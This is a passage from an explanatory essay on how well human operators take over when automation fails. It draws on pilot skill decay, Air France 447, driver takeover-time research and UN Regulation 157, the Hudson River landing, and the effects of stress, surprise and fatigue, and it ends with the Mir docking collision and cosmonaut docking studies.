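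This finding need not contradict the 747 experiment. Casner and colleagues counted an altitude error only when a pilot was more than 300 feet out, and a course error only when the needle had moved all the way across its scale. A pilot could become noticeably less smooth without crossing either threshold. Casner and colleagues also cited a 2010 study by Ebbatson and colleagues and agreed that hand-flying skills become rusty. Rustiness may do little harm on a routine approach but could matter a great deal when the aircraft has little margin for error.

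It is harder to show that automation caused the decline. Young, Fanjoy and Suckow (2006), in *Impact of Glass Cockpit Experience on Manual Flight*, surveyed 110 experienced pilots and had an instructor rate them in a training device with old-fashioned dials. Pilots who were more likely to use automated modes scanned the instruments less effectively and flew less well by hand. Heavy use of automation could have weakened their skills, but weaker pilots might also prefer to use automation. Either explanation is a reason to doubt a manual fallback, because the people who use the automation most would be the least ready to do without it.

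### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, flight 447, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. When the airspeed readings became unreliable, probably because of ice in the probes, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The aircraft crashed, and the NTSB later compared the accident with the 737 MAX crashes.

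The aircraft was still flyable. According to the French air accident investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012), the engines and control surfaces responded correctly to the pilots throughout. The flight computers had switched to a backup mode in which the aircraft would more or less hold its level by itself, and the pilot needed only moderate movements to keep the wings level. But this mode no longer prevented a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Under the procedure for unreliable airspeed, pilots were to set a suitable nose angle and thrust where necessary, which don't depend on the airspeed reading.

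The co-pilot who was flying made large sideways stick movements and pulled the nose up. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, his colleague announced that they had lost the speed readings, but neither pilot called for the procedure. The aircraft climbed and slowed down. The stall warning began to sound continuously 46 seconds after the disconnection, and the flying pilot selected full thrust and kept raising the nose. The aircraft stalled at about 38,000 feet and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board. It hit the water four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, although the original fault had lasted about a minute at most.

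Both co-pilots were qualified, and both had practised the unreliable-airspeed procedure in a simulator, one six months before the accident and the other four. But in that exercise the airspeed readings disagreed without setting off the many warnings that appeared on the real flight. Neither co-pilot had practised the procedure, or flying by hand, at high altitude. They had last practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, while qualifying on an earlier Airbus model, and they had expected the stall warning and prepared their response. At cruising altitude a much smaller increase in the angle of the wings sets off the warning, so the exercise did not teach them how close they would be to a stall.

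The flying pilot had flown 368 hours in the previous six months, with 16 landings, but the autopilot normally flies the cruise, and the BEA wrote of the "non-existence of manual flying at high altitude". Bainbridge's phrase about the formerly experienced operator doesn't quite fit him, because nobody had taught him to fly an airliner by hand at that height.

Training was only part of the explanation. The failure messages were unhelpful, and the surprise of the autopilot disconnection disrupted the crew's teamwork. The stall warning also stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots and returned when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to trigger the alarm. The BEA found that crews in earlier airspeed failures had also repeatedly not applied the procedure and had tended to treat stall warnings as false. Airbus, Air France and the authorities had considered the risk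 under control partly because a procedure existed, but, like Boeing with MCAS, they had not validated the response they were relying on.

### What practice restores

Refresher practice can restore a skill that an operator once had, but an operator who never learned the skill needs initial training. Casner and colleagues limited their fairly reassuring result for hand-flying to pilots who had mastered it early in their careers. The result may not hold for the next generation of pilots if flying schools put less emphasis on hand-flying.

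Practice also has to include the skills that fade. Eleven of the 16 pilots in the 747 experiment sometimes switched off the autopilot to stay sharp, but they kept the flight director on, so they were still following computed instructions by hand. Casner and colleagues thought this was probably not enough to maintain their instrument scanning. Pilots who sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better in the three failures than those who did not. This may be because airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, a possibility Casner had explored in a 2013 study of unexpected events.

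Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator where that is impractical. Operators can learn how a process generally behaves on a crude simulator, but they need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Trainers can't simulate faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted operators to practise general problem-solving strategies. After flight 447 crashed, the BEA recommended regular exercises in handling an approaching stall, including at high altitude, and training scenarios that contain surprises.

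No single practice interval suits every skill. Casner and colleagues concluded from the earlier research that well-learned hand-eye skills need occasional practice, while cognitive skills need it more often, however well the person first learned them. The US rules they described roughly follow this pattern. A pilot without passengers could wait almost two years between flights in good visibility, but only six months before flying on instruments. The 1971 experiment found significant losses after four months, which is some reason to think that six months is long for an unused skill. But a single test at four months can't show when the loss began or whether it was levelling off.

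The interval also affects what a test result means. Suppose that an operator's chance of diagnosing a fault is p₀ just after practice and falls by r each month, and that the next session, T months later, restores it fully. If the fault is equally likely to occur at any time, then

average chance of diagnosis = p₀ − rT/2

Suppose, for illustration, that p₀ is 90% and r is two percentage points a month. With yearly practice, the chance falls to 66% just before the next session and averages 78%. With practice every three months, it never falls below 84% and averages 87%. An examiner who tests operators at the end of each session would record 90% in both cases. Real forgetting may not be linear, but a test right after training will overstate readiness whenever the skill fades before the next session.

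### Why an early qualification goes out of date

Operators who qualify on a new automated system have usually just finished training, and some may also have done the job by hand for years. A few years later, they have spent most of their time monitoring, and their replacements may never have worked any other way. The equipment may be unchanged and its original test still valid, but the operators' results came from particular people when they were most practised. Those results are weak evidence of how well whoever is on duty now would perform. The same problem arises within a single posting when a cosmonaut has to dock a cargo ship by hand months after the last practice session.

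Years of normal service don't fill this gap, because automation can hide a weak skill. Strauch describes an airline captain who had failed two flight examinations, partly because he had trouble with instrument approaches, and passed each on the second attempt. He then usually let the autopilot fly those approaches. The autopilot controlled the aircraft's path but not its speed, which he managed adequately in at least three months of clear weather. In 1994, approaching Columbus, Ohio, in cloud and snow, he concentrated on the path and let the speed fall until the aircraft stalled and crashed.

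Operators may not notice that their own manual skills have declined. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill, but their performance on every manoeuvre was below the standard required for a US airline transport pilot's certificate.

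## Acting before time runs out

An operator may notice a failure, understand it and still have the skill to deal with it, and yet finish too late. To see where the time goes, it helps to split the required time into five parts:

required time = noticing + understanding + reaching the controls + acting + waiting for the system to respond

For a driver who is reading a phone while the car drives itself, noticing ends when the driver hears an alarm or sees the hazard. Understanding includes choosing what to do, such as whether to brake or steer. The driver then has to put the phone down and get both hands on the wheel and a foot on the pedal before acting. The last part depends on the machine, because even a car that brakes immediately needs time to slow down. The parts can overlap, as when a driver reaches for the wheel while still looking at the road, so adding up separate measurements may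 overstate the total time. A driver who picks the wrong action has to repeat some of the parts.

A remedy usually shortens only one part of the response. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the controls than to perceive and process the warning. A better alarm would save these drivers little time. It also would not have helped the ship whose master pressed a working override when there was no longer room to turn.

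### Why the slowest operators matter most

No operator can respond in less than zero seconds, but one who is asleep or confused can take a very long time. Response times therefore bunch together at the fast end and trail off slowly at the other. Analysts often describe them with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. It needs two numbers: the median m, which half of the operators beat, and the log standard deviation σ, which sets the spread. If t seconds are available, then

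P(too late) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/m) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the median is 5 seconds, σ is 0.6 and the available time is 10 seconds. Then ln(10/5)/0.6 is about 1.16, and about 12% of operators are too late. If fatigue raises the median to 7 seconds, about 28% are too late. The table adds a third case, in which the median stays at 5 seconds but the operators differ more from one another.

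| Invented case | Median | Average | Too late at 10 seconds | Time needed for 99% to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, σ = 0.6 | 5 s | 6.0 s | 12% | 20 s |
| Fatigued, σ = 0.6 | 7 s | 8.4 s | 28% | 28 s |
| More varied, σ = 0.8 | 5 s | 6.9 s | 19% | 32 s |

The average is below 10 seconds in every row, so an engineer who compared only the average with the limit would approve all three. In the second row, more than a quarter of the operators would still be too late. The third row shows that a test can find the same median as before and miss a large rise in failures. (Plotting the chance of failure against the available time gives what reliability engineers call a time-reliability curve.)

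The formula also assumes that everyone responds eventually. If 3% of operators never respond, extra time cannot bring the failure rate below 3%.

### What driving experiments have measured

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 drivers use an automated driving feature while either reading a newspaper or monitoring the car. The car prompted them to take back control when there was no emergency. Drivers who had been reading took longer, and their times varied more. Claims Journal (2017), an insurance trade publication, gives the full range as 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports the researchers' advice that designers should plan for the whole range of times, not just the average.

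The slowest driver, who took 25.7 seconds, may have been able to respond faster, since nobody was in danger and the drivers could reasonably have taken their time. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between drivers' ability to respond quickly and their motivation to do so, and suggest that drivers with time to spare use it to check the mirrors or adjust their seating position. The experiment is better evidence of how drivers respond to a non-urgent request than of how they respond when a lorry has stopped ahead.

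The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues covers both kinds of situation, using 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Drivers at the fast end only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, while those at the slow end had a 60-second countdown.

The researchers compared conditions within the same study to find out what lengthens a takeover. Drivers holding a device took 1.33 seconds longer on average. A visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds, which again suggests that moving the hands is a large part of the delay. Drivers took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available, and traffic added about half a second. They were 1.41 seconds slower when the warning was only visual than when it included sound, though this comparison rests on at most five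 studies. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers make up for slower reactions by being more cautious.

Drivers were also one second faster when they took over again, a large change given the overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Of the 129 studies, 92 tested the same people under more than one condition, so much of the evidence may come from drivers who had already practised in the experiment. Some studies also left out drivers who never responded, because they had no takeover time to average, so the published means omit some of the worst failures.

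Zhang and colleagues warned against using their results to decide how much time is safe, because crashes depend on the extreme cases and they had only averages. They found that studies with longer average times also had more variation (a correlation of 0.82), as expected if the times were lognormal with a fairly constant σ. In the 14 studies that reported both the mean and the median, the mean was about 12% higher. For a lognormal distribution, that implies a σ of roughly 0.48, somewhat below the invented 0.6. Using this lower σ in the first example would reduce the proportion of late operators from 12% to about 7%. But drivers on the road are likely to vary more than those in the studies, because experimenters try to keep conditions uniform.

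Newer research has not found a safe number of seconds either. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and concluded that no fixed allowance suits every driver and situation. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. Their review suggests that outcomes improve as the allowance rises above the time required, but get worse if it becomes unnecessarily long. A driver warned too early may take the warning for a false alarm. The proposal is sensible, but it makes the driver's safety depend on the prediction, which is likely to be least reliable for unusual drivers, who account for many of the slowest responses.

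Almost all of these experiments used driving simulators. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) studied ordinary driving. In cars with partial automation, drivers often take over without any request from the car, so there is no alarm to measure their response from. The study therefore timed the driver's first action relative to the moment when the automation disengaged. This is a reasonable substitute, but it can't show how long the driver took to notice the problem.

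### Hands on the wheel and stable control

Liang and colleagues found that researchers commonly measure takeover time up to one of two events. Some stop the clock when the driver is physically ready, for example with hands on the wheel. Others wait for the first deliberate input, usually defined as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Neither event means that the car is under control, so a takeover time measured either way doesn't show how long the driver took to regain control.

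After the first input, the driver still has to deal with the hazard and settle the car in its lane before the takeover is complete. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* calls this later phase stabilisation, and cites an experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing more to avoid a collision. A researcher who measured only the time until the driver braked would have recorded those takeovers as completed, and some might have had short times.

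Zhang and colleagues note that several studies found drivers braked or steered quickly but hazardously when they had little time or a heavy mental workload. A carmaker's test that rewards short takeover times may therefore favour a design that startles drivers into jerking the wheel.

*Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* uses a more complete measure. It adds the time to react, the time to engage the controls and the time until the car's sideways acceleration and rotation return to normal limits. It then compares the total with the available time:

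available time = (distance to hazard − required safety distance) / speed

For example, suppose a car detects an obstacle 200 metres ahead and must stay 20 metres clear of it. The car would reach that limit in about 10.8 seconds at 60 km/h, but in only 5.0 seconds at 130 km/h. A driver who touches the wheel after three seconds and needs another four to steady the car would succeed at the lower speed and fail at the higher one, even though the hands-on-wheel time is the same.

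### The ten-second transition demand

Some cars give their drivers almost no time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations that their automation could not handle. One issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who waited for the request would have had very little chance of keeping the car in the lane.

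International rules are stricter for automated lane keeping systems, which take over the driving on motorway-type roads. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the conditions for approving them. When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. It must intensify the warning within four seconds. If the driver has not taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally at least ten seconds after the demand started. It switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared, until it stops or the driver takes over. After a severe failure, it may start this manoeuvre immediately.

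A driver who takes 11 seconds finds the car slowing down and can still take control, so the ten seconds are not the available time in the sense used for the earlier example. If 12% of drivers missed the limit, some of their cars would probably stop on the motorway, which is dangerous but much better than driving on with nobody in control. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before that point even if the driver never responds.

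Raising the maximum speed made this fallback more important. The original regulation allowed these systems to operate at up to 60 km/h, and later amendments, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), raised the limit to 130 km/h. At that speed a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds, much further than the 200 metres in the earlier example, so it has to brake by itself when an obstacle appears suddenly. Slowing from 130 km/h at 4 metres per second squared takes about nine seconds, so a car that waited ten seconds before braking would stop about 19 seconds after the demand. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study took longer than that to take the wheel, so the car would already have stopped.

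To shorten the driver's response time, UNECE also requires the car to suspend whatever the driver is watching on its built-in displays as soon as it issues a transition demand. This removes one visual distraction but not a phone in the driver's hand, and Zhang and colleagues found that handheld devices caused a much longer delay.

The regulation gives drivers time to respond without making safety depend entirely on their response. This approach requires a safe state that the machine can reach by itself, and an airliner that has lost both engines does not have one. Nuclear engineers also have to decide how much to rely on people, and they have a rule about which actions they may leave to human operators.

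### US Airways flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 hit a flock of Canada geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. Each engine took in at least two birds, and the aircraft lost almost all its thrust while still below about 3,100 feet. The captain landed it on the Hudson River three minutes and 32 seconds after the strike, and all 155 people on board survived.

According to the NTSB's accident report, the captain took control about 12 seconds after the strike and called for the checklist for losing both engines five seconds later. The first officer, who had just finished his training, already had it out. About a minute after the strike, the captain told the controller that they might end up in the Hudson. A little over a minute later, he ruled out a second airport, Teterboro in New Jersey.

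Airbus had written the checklist for a failure above 20,000 feet, where a crew would have much more time. It was three pages long and included two 30-second waits while trying to restart the engines. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart them, but they were too badly damaged for anything the pilots did to help. The crew completed about a third of the checklist and never reached the part about landing on water. The full procedure would have taken far longer than they had, however well they worked. In an earlier accident, Swissair flight 111's smoke checklist would have taken 20 to 30 minutes, but the aircraft crashed about 20 minutes after the crew detected the fire.

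After the Hudson landing, investigators wanted to know whether the aircraft could have reached a runway. In April 2009 they took pilots to the Airbus training centre in Toulouse and had them fly the same failure in a simulator. They made 20 attempts from a point just before the bird strike, and discarded five because of poor data or simulator faults. These are the results of the other 15:

| Destination | Attempts | Successful landings |
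|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 8 |

The eight successful pilots had all turned towards the airport immediately after losing thrust. In one attempt to reach runway 13, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back, to allow for the time a real crew would need to recognise the problem and choose a course of action. That attempt failed. (The report leaves it slightly unclear whether this was one of the 15 or an additional run. If it was one of them, the record for immediate turns was eight out of 14.)

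Investigators had fully briefed the pilots on the manoeuvre, so they did not have to work out that both engines had failed, consider whether the engines would restart, or compare three possible landing places. They still failed in nearly half of the attempts. A crew that needed time to think would probably have done much worse. The captain told investigators that a turn towards LaGuardia would have been "an irrevocable choice". If he had found halfway there that he was too low, he would have been over Manhattan with no river to land on.

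A single failed attempt doesn't prove that a 35-second delay always made the runway unreachable, or show exactly when the last chance passed. Investigators also chose the 35 seconds as an allowance, and real crews would vary around it. But the comparison supports the NTSB's conclusion that landing on the river gave the people on board the best chance of survival. It also suggests that testers could correct for forewarning by measuring how long unwarned people take to recognise the same failure, then rerunning the test with that delay added. Using the full range of measured delays would be better than adding one typical value, since delays of 20 and 50 seconds might lead to different results.

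Forewarning operators weakens a test less if they fail anyway. The same investigators asked pilots in a simulator to land on water at a descent angle of half a degree, in line with the criteria used to certify the aircraft's structure for water landings. In 11 of 12 usable runs, the briefed pilots came down more steeply, at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. Only an Airbus test pilot using a special technique met the target. On the Hudson, the captain had touched down at 3.4 degrees. If pilots who have been told exactly what to do can't achieve the angle in a simulator, there is little reason to expect it from a crew with three and a half minutes to handle the whole emergency.

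## Stress, surprise and fatigue

Investigators briefed the pilots before they flew the Hudson failure in a simulator, and the pilots were in no danger. A crew in a real emergency may be frightened, surprised and short of sleep all at once. Each of these conditions can occur without the others, and each impairs people differently. Surprise and fatigue are easier to reproduce in a test than fear. An examiner can keep the failure secret or run the test at four in the morning, but can't make pilots in a simulator believe they are about to crash.

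### What acute stress does

*Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance* (Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan, 2015) distinguishes between a challenge and a threat. When a person faces a difficult situation, they breathe faster, their heart beats harder, and their attention turns to the problem. Their performance may even improve as long as they feel able to manage. Anxiety begins when the situation is threatening and the person doubts they can cope. It impairs attention and working memory, which holds a small amount of information while a person uses it.

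*Stress, Cognition, and Human Performance*, Staal's 2004 review for NASA, reports that attention narrows under stress to whatever seems most important. This helps an operator who is already focused on the right problem. But on a 737 MAX with its stick shaker activated, the most noticeable signal pointed to the wrong problem.

An operator with less working memory available finds it harder to remember which checklist steps are done, or to compare two explanations for the same warning. Decisions suffer because a person who can keep only one explanation in mind is likely to act on it. Movement is probably affected least, at least when the action is practised enough to need little thought, although anxiety can make fine control less accurate. A frightened pilot may therefore fly adequately but misdiagnose the failure.

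Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks much simpler than flying. Experimenters have used noise, heat, electric shocks and social threats to produce stress, and Dismukes and colleagues say it is unclear whether these all work in the same way. They found few well-controlled studies of expert pilots, so they also examined 12 airline accidents, identified 212 crew errors and sorted them into eight categories. Only one category covers errors in physically carrying out an action. The others include misreading the situation, mishandling several tasks at once, forgetting steps and communicating badly.

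The accidents can't show how many of these errors stress caused, because the crews also faced heavy workloads, uncertainty and time pressure. The sample also included no crews that had a similar emergency but avoided an accident.

### Being caught by surprise

Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expects and what is happening. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, distinguish it from startle, the bodily reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. A pilot may be surprised but not startled by a fault that develops slowly, and may still be startled by a loud bang they were expecting.

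One explanation for the effect of surprise uses the idea of a "frame", the mental picture into which a person fits new information. An operator who has the right frame when a failure occurs can go straight to the procedure, but one with the wrong frame first has to notice that the readings don't fit and then find a frame that explains them. This takes up attention and working memory and delays the first deliberate movement. It can also lead to a bad decision if the new frame is wrong too.

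In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies took the form they knew from training. When the same emergencies came in unfamiliar forms, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. Geven's explanation was that routine drills let pilots practise responding to an emergency but not recognising one.

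An airline that used only the familiar version would have recorded a perfect score. But the experiment doesn't fully separate surprise from unfamiliarity, because the second version changed both how the emergency looked and how predictable it was. Landman and colleagues add that the researchers did not report checking how surprised the pilots were.

One experiment gave twenty airline pilots the same stall twice in a moving simulator, once when they expected it and once as a surprise. The pilots averaged about 7,000 flying hours and had practised stall recovery in the simulator beforehand. Each time, a strong tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, while the simulator trimmed the nose up without the pilots noticing. For the expected stall, the pilots knew that they would stall at a landmark. For the surprise stall, they believed that the experiment had moved on to sensory illusions,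 and the stall began as they looked down to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles. The order of the two stalls varied between pilots.

The researchers scored each recovery on four criteria based on the FAA's advice. The table shows how many of the 20 pilots met each one.

| Criterion | Expected stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected the automatic throttle first | 11 | 6 |
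| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 | 6 |
| Pushed down promptly and for long enough | 10 | 5 |
| Used the trim to help | 9 | 3 |

On average, pilots met 2.3 of the four criteria when they expected the stall and 1.0 when they did not. No pilot did better when surprised. The average time to the first response rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, though the pilots must have spent part of that time looking back from the sickness scale. Yet every pilot recovered both times, and none came close to a critical safety limit. They lost an average of 1,508 feet of altitude when they expected the stall and 1,693 feet when surprised.

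The effect of surprise therefore depends on whether the examiner scores outcome or procedure. The pilots scored 20 out of 20 on outcome in both conditions, but surprise more than halved their score on procedure. Their mistakes did little harm because they had height to spare. Close to the ground, two more seconds and another 185 feet could use up the whole margin. The practice session was also short, and many pilots missed steps even when forewarned, so Landman and colleagues could not rule out that fully proficient pilots would resist surprise better.

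### The inverted-U curve

According to a popular account of stress, performance improves as arousal rises to an optimum and then declines, so the graph looks like an upside-down U. People usually trace the idea to a 1908 experiment in which Robert Yerkes and John Dodson used electric shocks to teach mice to choose a white box over a black one. The mice learned fastest with a medium shock when the boxes were hard to tell apart, but when the difference was obvious, they learned faster as the shock got stronger. The experiment measured how quickly mice formed a habit, so it is a weak basis for predicting how well a trained person will do a familiar job under threat.

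The curve also treats arousal as one quantity, although the usual bodily measures of it don't always change together. *Operator's Reliability During Spacecraft Docking Training on Board Mir and ISS* (Johannes, Bronnikov and colleagues, 2021) found that cosmonauts' heart rates were lower in space while their skin conductance, which rises with sweating, was higher. In the stall experiment, the pilots' heart rates rose by about 14 beats a minute whether or not they expected the stall, but their skin conductance rose more when they were surprised. To place those pilots on the curve, a researcher has to choose a measure, and can then explain almost any result by deciding afterwards which side of the peak they were on. The pilots' mistaken expectation is a more direct explanation of how they performed.

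The height of the graphs in Johannes and colleagues' paper shows how often each combination of arousal and performance occurred. They describe an inverted U in their data, but a hump in the middle of these graphs doesn't mean that performance was best there.

### Long hours awake

Operators can already be tired when a system fails and they have to take over. Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid measured the effect of fatigue in *Fatigue, Alcohol and Performance Impairment* (1997). Forty people repeatedly took a computer test of hand-eye coordination, once while staying awake for 28 hours and once while drinking alcohol. After 17 hours awake, they did about as badly as they did with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05%, the legal limit for driving in much of Europe. After 24 hours, they did as badly as they did at 0.10%. They reached 17 hours at three in the morning, when the body clock makes people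 sleepy anyway, so the figures combine the effects of time awake and time of day.

The effects of sleep loss also accumulate. *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (2003), by Hans Van Dongen and colleagues, describes an experiment that restricted people's sleep for two weeks. Those who got six hours or less a night developed deficits equal to as much as two nights without sleep. Their ratings of their own sleepiness suggested that they were largely unaware of the decline, so asking operators whether they feel fit for duty is a poor check.

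Tired people can respond normally for a while and then miss a signal altogether. These lapses of attention also cause very slow responses, which are hard to see in an average response time. Sleep loss makes it harder to keep information in working memory and to control movements precisely. Tired people also tend to stick with a decision when new evidence counts against it. An alarm may rouse a tired operator temporarily, which is one reason not to apply the laboratory figures directly to emergencies.

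### The Mir collision

On 25 June 1997, Vasily Tsibliyev, the commander of the Russian space station *Mir*, was steering an unmanned Progress cargo ship towards the station by remote control when it hit the Spektr module and punctured the hull. Tsibliyev was tired and out of practice, but he also had very little information about how fast the ship was moving.

Progress cargo ships normally docked with Kurs, an automatic radar system that Russia had to import from Ukraine after the Soviet Union broke up. Each ship burned up after its mission, so every delivery used up a set of Kurs equipment. Ellis (2000) reports in *Collision in Space* that Russia wanted its own alternative to avoid a 400% increase in cost. TORU, the existing manual backup, sent a cosmonaut's commands to the ship by radio and showed the cosmonaut the view from a camera on board.

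Cosmonauts had already docked cargo ships with TORU, but they had taken control within 200 metres of the station. Flight rules required them to abandon the docking if Kurs failed more than a kilometre away. Ground controllers wanted to find out whether TORU could also handle a long approach. In the first test, on 4 March 1997, Tsibliyev took over when the ship was 8 kilometres away and got no picture. He broke off the docking, and the crew guided the ship past the station by looking out of the windows. They guessed that it had missed by 30 to 200 metres.

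The controllers suspected that the Kurs radar had interfered with the video, so they switched the radar off for the second test. Tsibliyev therefore had no automatic readings of the ship's distance or speed. The other two crew members, Aleksandr Lazutkin and the American Michael Foale, were supposed to measure the distance with hand-held lasers, but they could not see the ship from the windows when they needed the readings.

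Tsibliyev took over at 6 kilometres. The ship was approaching at an estimated 6.5 metres per second instead of the planned 5.0, and he had to judge its speed from the size of the station on his screen. When an object is far away, its apparent size is roughly proportional to one divided by its distance, so

growth of the image per second ≈ closing speed / distance

At 6 kilometres, the station's image would grow by 0.083% a second at the planned speed and by 0.108% at the actual one. Tsibliyev had to detect this difference on a low-contrast screen, with the station against moving clouds. At 250 metres, a speed of 6.5 metres per second would make the image grow by 2.6% a second, which is much easier to see, but the ship would then be only 38 seconds from the station. NASA's *Collision and Recovery* quotes Foale's explanation that the image "didn't change in size very fast".

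According to Ellis, Tsibliyev realised that the ship was coming in too fast when it was about 250 metres away, a minute before the collision. He braked continuously and tried to steer clear, but the ship hit at about 3 metres per second. Later simulations showed that many other manoeuvres would have avoided the collision, as would making no manoeuvre.

Tsibliyev had a reputation as one of the best TORU operators, and earlier that year he had docked a crewed Soyuz spacecraft by hand. But *Mir* had no TORU simulator, and he had last used one on the ground four months before. Since then he had rested for only two days, while the crew dealt with a fire, coolant leaks and power failures, and he had slept badly for two weeks. Controllers had told him to save fuel. He also had a financial reason not to break off the docking, because Russian crews received bonuses for completing their planned work.

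Energia, the company that ran the station, mainly blamed the commander, Tsibliyev. According to the company's statement, reproduced by Cowing (1997) in *Valery Ryumin's comments at the STS-86 FRR (Flight Readiness Review)*, he braked too late, failed to cancel the ship's sideways motion and continued the approach when he should have put safety first. But Ryumin also admitted mistakes on the ground. Planners were encouraged by Tsibliyev's good results in simulations and by earlier successes with similar procedures, and they agreed to leave the flight engineer out of the operation. Ryumin conceded that the favourable results had apparently not been enough.

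A Russian commission put more weight on overwork and insufficient training. Its report blamed neither Tsibliyev nor mission control, according to The Irish Times' *Overwork led to 'Mir' problems, report says*.

A third explanation was that the rubbish the crew had filled the cargo ship with had moved its centre of mass. A large enough shift makes a ship rotate when the operator only wants it to move sideways. In simulations after the accident, some cosmonauts missed the docking target or hit the station, and the only one who braked successfully had partly ignored the instructions. But many of these simulations assumed a much larger shift than the real one, and NASA found that the ship's centre of mass had been well within acceptable limits. The shift therefore probably mattered little, and the simulations are weak evidence that other cosmonauts would have crashed too.

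Crew error and working conditions are compatible explanations. Tsibliyev did brake late, but nobody had given him a reliable way to tell that he was late. Fatigue and lack of practice probably made his task harder, but the accident can't be used to measure how much, because a rested commander would have had the same poor picture.

The same crew did much better in the next few minutes. They heard air hissing and felt their ears pop, and Lazutkin had seen the ship hit Spektr, so they knew which module to seal off. He and Foale wasted about a minute on a hatch cover that they couldn't untie and had to clear cables from the opening, but they closed the hatch about 11 minutes after the collision. Ellis estimates that the crew had about 28 minutes before they would have had to abandon the station. They were presumably more frightened than before and no less tired, but this failure was obvious,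 the task was simple, and they had time to recover from a mistake.

Fatigue continued to cause trouble afterwards. Lazutkin went two days without sleep, and about three weeks after the collision he disconnected the wrong power cable during a training exercise, which shut down the station's computer. NASA describes this as an easy mistake for a tired crew member.

### How reliably cosmonauts dock by hand

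An experiment called PILOT had begun on *Mir* in 1996 to measure how well cosmonauts could dock by hand during a mission. They used a computer simulator and, like Tsibliyev, had to judge speed and distance from a picture. But the simulated approaches started close to the station, so the experiment did not reproduce his long approach.

*Performance Assessment in the PILOT Experiment On Board Space Stations* (Johannes, Salnitski and colleagues, 2016) compared five cosmonauts on *Mir* with 12 who served on the International Space Station (ISS) between 2008 and 2011. Overall accuracy scores averaged 0.63 on *Mir* and 0.88 on the ISS. Scores for the final approach were much closer, at 0.81 and 0.84, though in a separate analysis the ISS crews were more accurate at the moment of contact.

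The cosmonauts' mean expected chance of a successful docking was 80%. A docking was successful only if every measure of speed and position at contact was within safety limits, so a failure was not necessarily a crash. Even so, one failure in five is a lot for trained people facing no danger.

Early results from *Mir* suggested that performance fell below safety requirements after about 90 days without practice. Tsibliyev had gone longer than that. The ISS cosmonauts used the research simulator every month and flew five dockings per session, whereas the *Mir* crews had flown three at irregular intervals. Regular practice is a likely reason for the improvement, but the ISS crews also had better graphics and more preparation before launch. The first *Mir* participants did not get the simulator until they were in space.

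The 2021 paper extended the research to 32 cosmonauts and found that skill on the ISS remained stable during missions. It combined accuracy with bodily effort in a single score:

reliability = performance × (1 − effort)

Effort is scaled from 0, a person's lowest measured arousal, to 1, the highest, so a cosmonaut who docks perfectly at half effort scores 0.5. The scores averaged 0.45 on *Mir* and 0.51 on the ISS, which does not mean that about half of the dockings succeeded. The score is based on the idea that someone working close to their limit has less in reserve for a real emergency. This is plausible, but the researchers had little opportunity to check it because they did not routinely take the same measurements during real dockings.

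Johannes and colleagues left out the two worst flights when they calculated a session's overall score. This makes it easier to follow a cosmonaut's underlying skill over time, but the worst flights matter most for safety. They recommended at least one session a month of five simulated dockings, because the skill has no everyday use on Earth.

### Practising under stress

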